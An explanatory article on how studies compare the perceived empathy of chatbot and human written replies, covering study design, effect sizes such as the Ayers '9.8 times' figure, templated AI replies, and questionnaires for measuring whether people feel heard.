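# Whether people rate AI as more empathic than humans in short text conversations, and how such comparisons are designed

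## What it means to say that an AI was rated more empathic than a person

In experiments on AI and empathy, human judges rate how empathic they find text written by an AI system and text written by people. The AI systems are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, which generate text from patterns in an enormous body of human writing. In most of these experiments, the judges rate the AI as more empathic. Ayers and colleagues reported this in 2023 after comparing AI and doctors' answers to patients' questions, and later teams reported it for other human writers, including crisis-line volunteers. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews of the research. All 19 effects collected in one review favoured the AI, as did 13 of the 15 studies in the other.

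The public mostly encounters the finding in headlines. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* and Live Science's *People find AI more compassionate than mental health experts, study finds* refer to the same four experiments.

The question matters in practice because many people already use chatbots for emotional support. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported doing so (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The share was 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). Higher figures often have a different denominator. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts) reports 31%, but only among regular LLM users, a group that excludes people who seldom or never use chatbots.

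### Four things the finding could mean

Suppose a woman named Dana writes, "I lost my job on Friday. Eleven years, and I still haven't told my husband." She receives the reply, "Eleven years is a long time. It makes sense that you haven't found the words for him yet." Someone who calls this reply empathic could be making any of four claims.

One reading of "more empathic" is that the writer has more empathy. Psychologists disagree about what empathy involves. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," the psychologist Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) uses a common scheme with three parts: recognising what another person feels (cognitive empathy), coming to feel something similar (emotional empathy) and wanting to help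 (motivational empathy). These are all states of the writer, but judges see only the text. If they do not know where it came from, they will rate the same text the same way however it was produced. Ratings therefore cannot show that an AI feels anything, or that the people rated lower felt less, since a crisis-line volunteer may feel deeply for someone and still type two flat sentences.

*Expressed empathy* is the signs of understanding and care in the text itself. The reply to Dana repeats her eleven years and treats her silence at home as reasonable, and anyone can point to the phrases that do this. Gueorguieva and colleagues listed ten such "tactics", including paraphrasing, validating a feeling and disclosing a similar experience, and identified them in more than 4,500 replies.

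*Perceived empathy* is a rater's judgement of how empathic a reply is. It does not depend only on the number of signs of empathy in the reply. In the first of the two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, human and AI replies each contained an average of a little over five different tactics for expressing empathy, yet raters found the AI replies more empathic.

Only Dana can judge whether she *feels heard*, meaning that she had a say and received attention, empathy and respect. Researchers measure this with separate questionnaires. A stranger might admire the reply while Dana notices that it doesn't help her with Monday morning. Users can also perceive some parts of empathy in a chatbot but not others, which a single score doesn't show. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who had perceived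 empathy from a chatbot. Most thought it lacked caring and emotional resonance, but its understanding and helpfulness still led them to confide in it.

The comparisons measure expressed empathy, perceived empathy or feeling heard. A result about one of these need not hold for the others.

### The five choices in every comparison

To compare a human reply to Dana with an AI reply, researchers have to decide who writes the replies, who rates them, what the raters learn about the writer, which questions they answer, and when they answer them.

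The *source* of a message is whoever or whatever actually wrote it. "A person" could be a paid stranger online, a doctor or a relative. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), the study behind the headlines quoted above, used human replies from five online participants in two of its experiments and from five crisis-line volunteers in the other two. Its AI replies came from one version of GPT-4, which the researchers asked for an appropriate empathetic response.

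Researchers also decide how many messages Dana receives and whether they depend on what she writes. She might get a single reply. She might instead take part in a *scripted exchange*, in which her partner's messages are written in advance and stay the same whatever she types, or a *live conversation*, in which each message responds to the ones before it. Only a live conversation tests whether the partner can respond to something she mentions halfway through.

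Dana is the *recipient*, the person the message is addressed to, and she can report how it felt. A *third-party rater* judges messages addressed to somebody else. In the most common design, according to the APS Observer's *Teaching* column on a review of 23 studies, researchers collect human and AI replies to descriptions of people in need of support, and a separate group of third-party raters scores them. Participants in the Toronto experiments read short first-person descriptions that the researchers had prepared, so none of them rated a reply to their own trouble. Live Science mistakenly reported that participants gave information about their own experiences and then assessed the answers.

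The rater can also be an AI model. Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* (2026) reports that AI models identify empathy in text conversations almost as well as human experts and much better than non-experts. The models judge the empathy expressed in the text, and no outside judge, human or AI, can determine whether Dana felt heard.

The *label* is what participants are told about who wrote a message, and it may differ from the source. Researchers can give Dana an AI's reply and tell her that a person wrote it, or the reverse, or they can leave the label off. Participants are *blind* when nobody has told them the true source, though they may still guess it. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude in their review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, that people rate text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The claim that raters preferred the AI is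 therefore incomplete without an account of who they thought wrote the text.

The result can also depend on how the question is worded. Festor and colleagues asked raters of relationship advice whether the author seemed to detect the other person's emotional state, to experience similar emotions or situations, and to be motivated to engage empathetically. AI-written advice scored higher than human-written advice on detecting emotions and on motivation, but had no consistent advantage on experiencing similar emotions or situations.

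In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe participants who rated AI replies as better and more empathic than human ones but, when asked to choose, preferred to receive empathy from a human. Wenger calls this the "AI empathy choice paradox". It is a paradox only if people's ratings and choices should agree, and people may want a human reply for reasons that have little to do with how well it reads.

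The last choice is when to collect the ratings. Third-party raters usually score a reply as soon as they have read it, and recipients often give their ratings within minutes of a conversation. Researchers could also ask Dana after a month, since her rating on Sunday evening cannot reflect whether the reply helped her tell her husband on Monday.

### Random assignment and who is compared with whom

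If Dana picked her own correspondent, her rating would be hard to interpret. People who choose an AI may be lonelier or fonder of new technology than those who choose a human, and either trait could raise or lower their ratings. *Random assignment* avoids this problem by having a computer choose for each participant with the equivalent of a coin toss. Before the experiment starts, the groups then differ only by luck, and large groups differ very little. If their ratings later differ by more than luck can explain, the difference must come from what the researchers did differently to the groups.

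Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if people stay in the groups they were assigned to. Festor and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a human label, an AI label or no label, then dropped 288 of the initial 931 because they could not correctly recall their instructions. The final groups had 218, 268 and 155 people. Simple random assignment rarely produces sizes that uneven, so the exclusions probably affected some groups more than others, and the remaining groups may differ in how carefully their members read. Readers can look for such exclusions and check whether the result holds when the researchers include everyone.

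Researchers can compare human and AI replies in two ways. In a *between-person* comparison, some participants get a human reply and others get an AI reply, and the researchers compare the groups' ratings. In a *within-person* comparison, each participant rates both. Many experiments combine the two. For example, Ovsyannikova and colleagues showed every participant a human reply and an AI reply to each description, and in two of their experiments they randomly assigned participants either to see who wrote each reply or not to be told.

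Within-person comparisons need fewer people because differences between generous and harsh raters largely drop out when each person rates both kinds of reply. The drawback is that raters see the replies side by side, which almost nobody does in ordinary life. Dana would get only one reply to her message, and it might look curt beside a longer, smoother one even if she might have welcomed it on its own. In a live conversation, whoever comes second also meets a person who has already told the story once, so researchers need to randomise the order.

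### How large a difference is: the effect size d

Different experiments use different scales, and a gap of half a point means more on a 5-point scale than on a 100-point one. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the spread of the scores. The *effect size d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individual scores typically lie from their group's mean:

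d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / standard deviation

In a hypothetical experiment, people in Dana's position each receive one reply and rate its empathy from 1 to 7. Ratings average 5.4 in the group that receives AI replies and 4.8 in the group that receives human replies, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Then d = (5.4 − 4.8) / 1.5 = 0.4.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends a measure that readers can understand without a feel for standard deviations: the probability that a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group gave a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group. Here the average difference is 0.6 and each group has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.12. The average difference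 is therefore 0.6 / 2.12 = 0.28 standard deviations above zero, which on a normal (bell-shaped) curve gives a probability of about 61%. Dividing d by √2 and looking up the result in a table of the normal curve gives the same answer. If the groups did not differ, the probability would be 50%. A d of 0.4 is therefore a real but modest difference, with the person who received the human reply giving the higher rating in about 39% of pairs.

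The 61% is calculated as if scores were bell-shaped with similar spread in both groups, but empathy ratings often bunch near the top of the scale. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated skewed and unevenly spread data and found that d stayed accurate while the probability converted from it could be very inaccurate. Their simulated groups differed by far more than the groups in empathy studies usually do, but the percentage is still best read as an approximation.

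Researchers running within-person studies may instead divide the gap by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. Suppose the same people had rated both replies, with the same means and spreads, and their two ratings correlated at 0.8. The differences would then have a standard deviation of 0.95, and the same gap of 0.6 points would give a d of 0.63. That corresponds to about 74% of people rating the AI reply higher than the human one, which is a different quantity from the 61%. Two papers can therefore report 0.4 and 0.63 for an identical gap, so a reader has to check which standard deviation was used.

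By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, though Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and prefers to compare an effect with related findings. Ovsyannikova and colleagues planned two of their experiments around a d of 0.4, which they describe as average for social psychology. For AI against human replies, Gueorguieva and colleagues quote a pooled estimate of 0.54 from the review with 19 effects, using Hedges' *g*, a version of d corrected for small samples. If this is read as a between-person d, the AI reply would get the better score in about 65% of random pairings, and the human reply in the rest.

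## Comparing written replies: the designs and what they found

Most of the evidence that people rate AI as more empathic than humans comes from studies in which third-party raters score single written replies. This common design is also the easiest to run, because researchers can gather all the text before they recruit raters.

### How researchers build the comparison

These studies start with prompts, the messages that call for a reply. Some teams take real ones from forums or patient records, and others write their own. Real messages contain the odd details that people in trouble mention. But a public forum post may have been in the AI's training text, along with the human answers to it. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for six of the 15 studies in their review, *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, though they think its influence is probably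 small.

Researchers get the AI's replies by pasting each message into a fresh session, with or without an instruction to be empathic. The human replies either already exist, like a doctor's answer on a forum, or come from writers recruited for the study. This choice matters a good deal because a recruited writer knows that the task is to show empathy, while the doctor may only have wanted to say whether a swallowed toothpick is dangerous.

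The researchers then hide the source of each reply by deleting phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", shuffling the order and presenting the replies under neutral names. Several raters score each reply, and the researchers average the scores.

The human and the AI reply to the same messages, so a gap in ratings cannot arise because one of them had easier messages to answer. Voice, facial expression and typing speed do not affect the ratings. The replies also stay fixed, so another team can show them to new raters years later.

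The drawback is that the exchange ends after the first reply. If Dana has lost her job and hasn't told her husband, a friend might ask, "What's making it so hard to tell him?" In a conversation, that might be the most useful thing anyone could write, because she would answer it. Raters see only an eight-word question with no answer. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused a set of doctors' forum answers but left out those that asked for further information, because they implied that the exchange continued.

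### Where "9.8 times" comes from

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues randomly drew 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer strangers' medical questions and moderators check the doctors' credentials. In December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session running GPT-3.5.

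Three health professionals from a team of five then read each question with both answers, chose the better answer, and rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" by each from 1 ("not empathetic") to 5 ("very empathetic"). They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the doctors' answers averaged 2.15.

The figure of 9.8 is a ratio calculated from the same ratings. Ayers and colleagues counted the answers with an average score of at least 4, the level they called "empathetic". ChatGPT had 88 such answers out of 195 (45.1%) and the doctors had 9 (4.6%), and 45.1 / 4.6 = 9.8.

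The ratio is unstable because so few of the doctors' answers reached the "empathetic" threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the doctors runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, or from about 4 answers to 15, and those limits would give ratios of 22 and about 6. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the answers that reached the threshold or those that missed it. The doctors missed it in 95.4% of their answers and ChatGPT in 54.9%, so the doctors missed it 1.7 times as often. The ratio of 9.8 compares how often answers reached the threshold, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT was 9.8 times as empathic.

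Two features of the study could have enlarged the gap. All five raters were co-authors, who knew what the study was about, though not the source of each answer. ChatGPT's answers were also much longer, averaging 211 words against the doctors' 52. Ayers and colleagues found that the doctors' longer answers did better, but raters still preferred ChatGPT in 62% of evaluations involving the longest quarter. That quarter began at 62 words, so this was still a comparison of short answers with long ones.

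Ruben and colleagues recruited people online, instead of using co-authors, to rate answers to 65 of the questions, and kept the 1,454 who passed their attention checks. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient and rated the answer. ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.25 and the doctors' 2.60, a gap of 0.65 points, compared with 1.5 among the original raters. ChatGPT's answers scored higher whether participants believed that a doctor or a chatbot had written them. The reported effect size (d = 0.56) is based on the standard deviation of the differences within pairs of answers. Using the standard deviation of the scores themselves gives about 0.83.

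So the direction of the result did not depend on five co-authors, though its size may have. Neither study shows how doctors write to their own patients because, as Ruben and colleagues point out, the doctors were anonymous volunteers answering strangers, perhaps haphazardly and with no continuing responsibility for them.

The wider medical literature also favours AI on average, but the size of the difference varies widely. Howcroft and colleagues were able to combine 13 results, all for versions of ChatGPT, and found an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in its favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). Individual results ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT, the latter in a study of replies to patients' complaints. The reviewers estimated that 97% of the variation between results was due to differences between the studies rather than chance,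 so the average is a poor predictor for any particular hospital or model. Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports an average of about 1.0.

The review's figure of d = 1.91 for the study by Ayers and colleagues is based on scores already averaged over three raters. Averages vary less than single ratings, which makes d larger. Fourteen of the 15 studies used a home-made measure, mostly a single question. The one with a validated questionnaire found the smallest advantage for AI, 0.15, though it covered only four patient emails. Both studies that favoured humans concerned dermatology. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full-length answers scored significantly higher than the clinicians' answers, but its brief answers did not.

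### Writers who were trying to be empathic

Forum doctors are easy to outscore on empathy, since nobody had asked them for it. Ovsyannikova and colleagues set a harder test by asking online participants and crisis-line volunteers for compassionate replies to ten short descriptions, five of happy events and five of painful ones. Seven members of the research team ranked ten online writers, and the study used the top five. It included every reply the AI generated.

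Raters scored each reply on three statements: that it reflected the emotional state in the description, that it was compassionate, and that it was impersonal (reverse-scored). The table gives the AI's average minus the human average on the resulting 1-to-5 scale.

| Human writers | Number of raters | AI lead with the source hidden | AI lead with the source disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected online participants | 54 | 0.58 | not tested |
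| Selected online participants | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | 0.50 |

The lead corresponds to a d of 0.73 in the experiment with 54 raters and, calculated from the test statistic, about 0.75 in the one with 58. Both values divide the average difference by the standard deviation of the raters' differences.

Disclosing the source of each reply cut the AI's lead in ratings by more than half in both experiments that tested it, but did not remove it. Raters asked to pick the better reply showed a similar pattern. They chose the AI's over a crisis volunteer's 74% of the time when they did not know the source and 62% of the time when they did (d = 1.02 and 0.47, relative to an even split). Because disclosure put true labels on both replies at once, these experiments cannot determine whether it made raters judge the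 AI's replies less favorably, the human ones more favorably, or both.

The claim that AI did "better than crisis responders" needs qualification. The volunteers were trained for telephone calls with people in crisis, but in this study they wrote replies to situations the researchers had made up, with no real recipient. In a supplementary comparison, their replies were rated no more compassionate than those of the selected online participants, which suggests that the task did not draw on their training. The study also included only five volunteers. Recruiting more raters makes the estimate for those five more precise, but gives no information about the line's other volunteers.

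The AI's lead was larger for painful events than for happy ones in all four experiments. In the experiment with 54 raters, the lead was 0.85 points for painful events and 0.32 for happy ones.

Researchers at Manchester and Durham divided painful situations further, by emotion. Their five studies, with 1,233 participants, appeared in the journal *Emotion* in July 2026, according to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026). They compared messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with messages from people, using ordinary situations such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. They did not tell participants the source, though many guessed it correctly. When the situation involved anger or fear, participants found the AI messages more supportive and felt more positive after reading them,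 for instance calmer. AI and human messages did equally well when the situation involved sadness.

That seems to conflict with the Toronto result, where the painful descriptions included sad ones and the AI's lead was largest. The two teams used different models and writers, and asked different questions. A reader can find a reply to a sad story very compassionate without feeling any better.

The preprint of the *Emotion* paper, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, covers four studies, with 279, 309, 196 and 188 participants. The study with 309 participants compared AI messages with human ones. The preprint's abstract reports greater emotional improvement and higher supportiveness for the AI messages, without limiting either result to particular emotions. Anyone quoting the preprint is therefore likely to claim more than the later account supports.

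### What the raters may be responding to

Length cannot fully explain AI's higher empathy ratings, because some models outscored humans with much shorter replies. In the smaller of the two studies by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 27 writers with psychology degrees or similar training answered Reddit posts in 234 words on average. GPT-4 Turbo also averaged 234 words, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 averaged 147 and 166. Raters who did not know the source gave the human replies 3.71 out of 5 for empathy and the three models between 4.14 and 4.20, a difference of about d = 0.4 for each model.

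To look for differences in wording, Ruben and colleagues had eleven trained students, who did not know the source of each answer, score the forum answers for 13 features on a scale from 1 to 3. ChatGPT's answers showed more personalised listening (2.41 against 1.56 for the doctors) and more validation of the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19). The widest gap was in how hurried an answer seemed (1.11 against 2.42). Answers with more validation, reassurance and similar features also received higher empathy ratings. But these features tend to occur together, and longer answers have room for more of them, so the correlations do not show which one raters reward.

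To isolate the effect of emotional validation, the Manchester and Durham team added or removed sentences such as "I totally understand why you feel sad" and left the rest of the message unchanged. This made no difference to how helpful participants found the message, Durham University reports. But specific advice that a person could act on, such as a breathing technique or a step-by-step way of rethinking the situation, improved how people felt whether the message came from a human or an AI. The preprint's study with 188 participants identifies such advice as a key reason for the AI's advantage.

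This is compatible with the forum results, since validation could raise perceived empathy while doing little for helpfulness or mood. But it changes the practical lesson, because if the advantage lies in concrete suggestions, people can learn to offer them. *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing* likewise attributes the AI's lead in a related task to skill, as its title indicates.

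### A template that readers like

Gueorguieva and colleagues also examined the order in which writers use their tactics. They coded each reply as a sequence of tactics and searched for patterns that fitted as many AI replies, and covered as much of each reply, as possible. In one pattern that did very well, the reply may open with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases and validates, may add encouragement, and moves on to advice and information tied to the person's situation. After that it alternates between reassurance and more advice.

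A reply to Dana that follows this pattern would read roughly like this: "I'm so sorry to hear this. Losing a job after eleven years is a shock, and it's understandable that you haven't told your husband. You're stronger than you think. It might help to choose a quiet moment and write down what you want to tell him. Many people find that the first sentence is the hardest. This doesn't define you." There is nothing wrong with this reply, but a reader who has used a chatbot for a few weeks may recognise it as a chatbot's before the end of the second sentence.

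In the study with the psychology-trained writers, the full pattern matched 83% to 90% of each AI model's replies and 40% of the human replies. Because the researchers had built the pattern from those same replies, they also tested it on replies to 1,000 new posts, using three newer models and highly rated Reddit comments as the human replies. It matched 60% to 83% of the AI replies and 6.4% of the human ones. In the AI replies it matched, the pattern covered more than 80% of the tactics.

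The drop from 40% to 6.4% shows how much the human result depends on who is writing. Of the Redditors' comments, 68% disclosed something personal. The pattern doesn't include self-disclosure, and the models in the smaller study never used it. The AI result is also limited, because every model in that study received the same instruction, which asked for an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words. A different instruction, or a chatbot that remembers the user, might produce less uniform replies.

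Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that raters score the AI replies highly because they follow this template. This is plausible but not established, because the AI replies also differ from human ones in other ways. A direct test would be to compare ratings of human replies that follow the template with ratings of human replies that don't, or to instruct a model not to use the template and see whether its ratings fall.

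### One reply and many

Someone who reads only one AI reply can't tell whether it follows a template. They can judge only whether it suits the message it answers, and a well-chosen formula may suit it perfectly. If the same opening appeared five evenings in a row, it might look like inattention.

The rating experiments test only limited exposure to AI replies. Ruben and colleagues showed each participant one answer, and the AI was still rated higher, so its advantage does not require a weaker human reply alongside it. Most raters in the Toronto experiments read ten AI replies and ten human ones, and again rated the AI higher, so the advantage evidently persists across ten replies. But averaging each rater's ten scores hides any decline from first to last, and the replies answered ten different people. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the "predictable cadence" of AI replies to become noticeable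 after multiple interactions. This is a prediction, since their own raters each saw four to eight replies from a mix of humans and models.

The nearest evidence comes from transcripts of conversations. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, used the same ten tactics to measure how often a supporter repeats one from one turn to the next:

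stickiness = P(tactic appears in this turn, given that it appeared in the previous turn)

The figure was 0.27 for human supporters and between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some of the difference arises because the models gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns, and anything that common will often appear twice in a row. But the models were also much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it than if they hadn't, while for humans the previous turn made little difference. A standard automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave consecutive human turns and consecutive AI turns almost the same scores, so it did not detect the repetition.

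People who encountered more repetition were less willing to talk to the AI again, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and does not show that repetition put them off. Someone whose problem isn't improving may get the same advice repeatedly and lose interest because of both the repetition and the lack of progress. The human and AI figures also come from different sets of conversations, 50 between people and 322 between people and chatbots, and the models are several generations old. Training also appears to reduce repetition. Zhan and colleagues trained a small model to vary its tactics, which reduced repetition by 26% and improved its empathy scores, although another AI model assigned those scores.

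Researchers could test the effect of repeated reading without a conversation by randomly assigning people to read one, ten or fifty AI replies, then having everyone rate the same final reply. If ratings fell as people read more replies, first-time readers' ratings would overstate how empathic regular users find the same text.

### What a rater can know and a recipient can know

A group of third-party raters is better placed than the recipient to answer questions about the text itself, such as whether a reply shows signs of understanding that most readers recognise. Twenty people can score the same reply to Dana, so researchers can separate the quality of the reply from the generosity of any one rater. Dana can give only one score, which will partly reflect her mood.

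Raters don't know what Dana left out of her message. If a reply suggests telling her husband over a quiet dinner, a rater may find that thoughtful, while Dana knows that he works nights. The rater also has nothing at stake. Howcroft and colleagues found that all the evaluators in the 15 medical studies were observers, and they warn that patients receiving the care might have judged differently.

Even among observers, the choice of rater changes the result. In one of the dermatology studies, doctors rated the human answers as significantly more empathic, while non-doctors showed only a tendency to do so. In a study of questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease, patients with lupus who read the English answers put ChatGPT 1.32 points ahead on a scale from 0 to 10, and rheumatologists put it 0.13 ahead. For the Chinese answers, ChatGPT's lead was larger among rheumatologists (0.48) than among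 patients (0.18). In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel judged replies to messages from people with cancer. The doctors and the chatbot both had a median empathy score of 4 out of 5, but the distribution slightly favoured the doctors.

Ruben and colleagues asked raters to imagine that they were the patient, a compromise that some research supports. This directs raters' attention to the patient, but it cannot give them the patient's history or fear. Getting closer to the patient's experience requires people to write about their own troubles and rate the replies they receive. Yin, Jia and Wakslak ran an experiment of this kind and found that recipients felt more heard by AI replies than by human replies, as long as they did not know the source.

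A recipient may also want something a written reply can't provide. Sarah Walker, a researcher on the *Emotion* paper, says of suggesting a walk to someone who is upset, "We don't just suggest the walk, we go on it" (University of Manchester).

A well-run comparison of written replies therefore shows only that a particular group of readers, not knowing the source, found a particular set of AI replies more empathic than certain people's replies to the same messages. This is close to what a clinic needs to know about how its draft answers will come across, although accuracy also matters. It is much less informative for someone who expects to write to a chatbot every evening, and whose later messages may correct a misunderstanding in the first reply or ignore its advice.

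## Measuring whether someone felt heard

Researchers measure whether someone felt heard by asking them, usually with a short questionnaire right after the conversation. Some questions are about how the person felt, some about what their conversation partner did, and some about what the partner thought or felt. An AI can score higher than a human on one kind of question and lower on another, so the choice of questionnaire can determine the result.

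### The Feeling Heard Scale

Roos, Postmes and Koudenburg (2023), in *Feeling heard*, developed a questionnaire to measure this experience after finding research on it scattered across studies of couples, healthcare, organisations and communication. They describe five components. *Voice* is being able to say what one wanted to. *Attention*, *empathy* and *respect* are what the speaker perceives in the listener, and *common ground* is the sense that the two understand each other. Dana might find a partner attentive and respectful but still lack voice if the subject changed before she could mention her husband.

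Roos and colleagues wrote 16 statements about a conversation, which respondents rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). They asked 194 Dutch adults to recall an online conversation in which they had felt heard, or one in which they had not. Ratings of the components of feeling heard, such as attention and respect, rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.99. This suggested that the components were not separate experiences, so the researchers used a single score. It combines eight of the statements, because the other eight either duplicated others or had little to do with them.

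In a second survey, 1,000 US adults recalled a conversation in which they had wanted to express something or get something done. The eight answers were highly consistent with one another (omega = 0.93, where 1 would be perfect consistency). People who had felt less heard were more inclined to avoid another conversation with the same person, and feeling heard accounted for 38% of the variation in that inclination. This is good evidence that the scale measures something people care about, though the survey recorded intentions, not later behavior. Scores were almost unrelated to whether people already knew their partner (r = 0.08), so the scale is suitable for conversations between strangers.

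For studies with little room for questions, Roos and colleagues suggest using only the central statement, "In this conversation, I felt heard by the other(s)". It correlated at 0.71 with the rest of the scale, so it captures about half of the variation (0.71² ≈ 0.50). If an AI and a human differ by d = 0.40 on the full scale, and the rest of the variation in the single answer is unrelated to who the partner was, the difference on the single item will be about 0.71 × 0.40 = 0.28. Because the number of participants needed grows with 1/d², a study using the single item needs about twice as many people as one using the full scale.

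The Dutch respondents often said they felt heard because they got what they had come for. Roos and colleagues left this reason out of the scale because people can feel heard without getting their way. Both surveys relied on remembered conversations, but the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment that compared audio with text conversations. They did not design the scale with machines in mind.

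A rating of feeling heard doesn't show whether the partner understood correctly. Someone may feel understood by a partner who has mistaken their shame for anger. Researchers can check this separately by asking the partner to estimate what the person feels and comparing the estimate with the person's own report, a measure called *empathic accuracy*. This accuracy seems to be distinct from empathy as measured by questionnaires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* reports no significant correlation between people's scores on various empathy scales and their accuracy at reading others, although those scales measure the respondent's own empathy, not whether they felt heard.

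### Responsiveness, insensitivity and listening

Psychologists who study couples have long measured *perceived partner responsiveness*, which is close to feeling heard. It is the extent to which people feel that a partner understands, validates and cares for them. The older questionnaire on the University of Rochester's *Research Measures* page covers understanding and validation. Roos and colleagues used an 18-item version, rated from 1 to 9.

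Its successor, the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity scale, has 16 statements, each rated from 0 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Its developers gave 2,334 people 246 candidate statements from 19 earlier measures and found two dimensions in the answers. Eight of the final statements therefore measure responsiveness ("really listened to me", "was understanding") and eight measure insensitivity ("dismissed my concerns too easily").

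The insensitivity items are useful in AI comparisons. A vague, polite reply to Dana would score low on both responsiveness and insensitivity. A reply telling her that plenty of people lose their jobs would score low on responsiveness but high on insensitivity. A questionnaire with only positive statements may hardly distinguish the two replies.

Crasta, Rogge and colleagues' *PRI Handout* (2025) explains how to adapt the wording. Researchers fill in whom the statements are about and add a time frame, such as "During our discussion" for a laboratory task. The scale has been validated for romantic partners, friends and relatives, so using it for a stranger or a chatbot goes beyond that validation. Some statements also assume a shared history, such as one saying that telling the partner about a worry "only made things worse". The four-item short form of each half avoids most of this problem.

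Scales of *perceived listening quality* focus on the listener's conduct, such as paying attention and not judging. A typical statement is "the other person was willing to listen to me", which Roos and colleagues included in a longer questionnaire on conversational intimacy, with answers from 1 to 7. It was among the statements most typical of that questionnaire, and the total intimacy score correlated with feeling heard at more than 0.80. Statistical tests still supported treating intimacy and feeling heard as distinct, but measuring both in the same study will add little information beyond measuring one.

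People can be listened to well and still not feel heard. For *Feeling Heard*, Kriz, Kluger and Lyddy (2021) interviewed 41 bank employees and collected 81 stories about being listened to, or not, at work. The two kinds of story often could not be distinguished by what happened in the conversation alone. Employees felt heard when the listener met their needs and expectations, which sometimes required action afterwards. If a manager listened well but then did nothing, the employee could stop feeling heard. A scale completed at the end of a chat cannot measure this later change.

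### Empathy scales for messages and machines

Researchers have also borrowed scales from different settings. In 2010, the communication researcher Lijiang Shen published a 12-item scale of *state empathy*, meaning empathy at a particular moment. It measured how much people who saw a persuasive message empathised with its characters. In a related experiment, *Mitigating psychological reactance*, 289 participants watched public service announcements about smoking or drunk driving.

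Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy*, revised six of Shen's items for people who had just discussed a news article in a text chat. Participants rated each item from 0 (none at all) to 4 (completely). Two items each covered sharing feelings ("they experienced the same/similar emotions as you"), understanding a view ("they can see your point of view") and relating to the situation in the article. Scoring these three parts of empathy separately can show where an AI falls short, which a single empathy score can't.

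The revision also reversed the direction of the questions. Shen's respondents rated their own empathy for someone else, while Liu and colleagues' participants rated someone else's empathy for them. Shen's validation is therefore little evidence that the six revised items are valid. The direction is worth checking in every paper, because *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used the State Empathy Scale to measure users' empathy *towards* the AI.

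Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) designed the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) specifically for machines because they doubted that questionnaires about human empathy would be valid for systems that users may not believe can feel anything. They interviewed 18 experts, drew up 100 statements, and cut these to ten with the help of further experts and several hundred participants. Respondents rate each statement on a slider from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Six statements cover emotional responsiveness, such as "The system considered my mental state", and four cover understanding and trust, such as "The system understood my goals".

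The scale is consistent and stable. When 51 participants rated the same kind of material again after 12 weeks, their total scores agreed closely with the first ones (intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scale also separated systems designed to be empathic from purely functional ones (d = 2.12). This was an easy test, comparing, for example, a robot that offers comfort during a board game with an app that logs the moves. The differences between a competent chatbot and a competent human supporter will be far smaller. Participants also watched or imagined somebody else using these systems rather than using them themselves.

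A more basic drawback of PETS for comparisons with humans is that every statement refers to "the system". Participants who aren't supposed to know whether they talked to a person would find out from the questionnaire. Replacing "the system" with "my chat partner" solves this, but nobody has validated the reworded scale for human partners.

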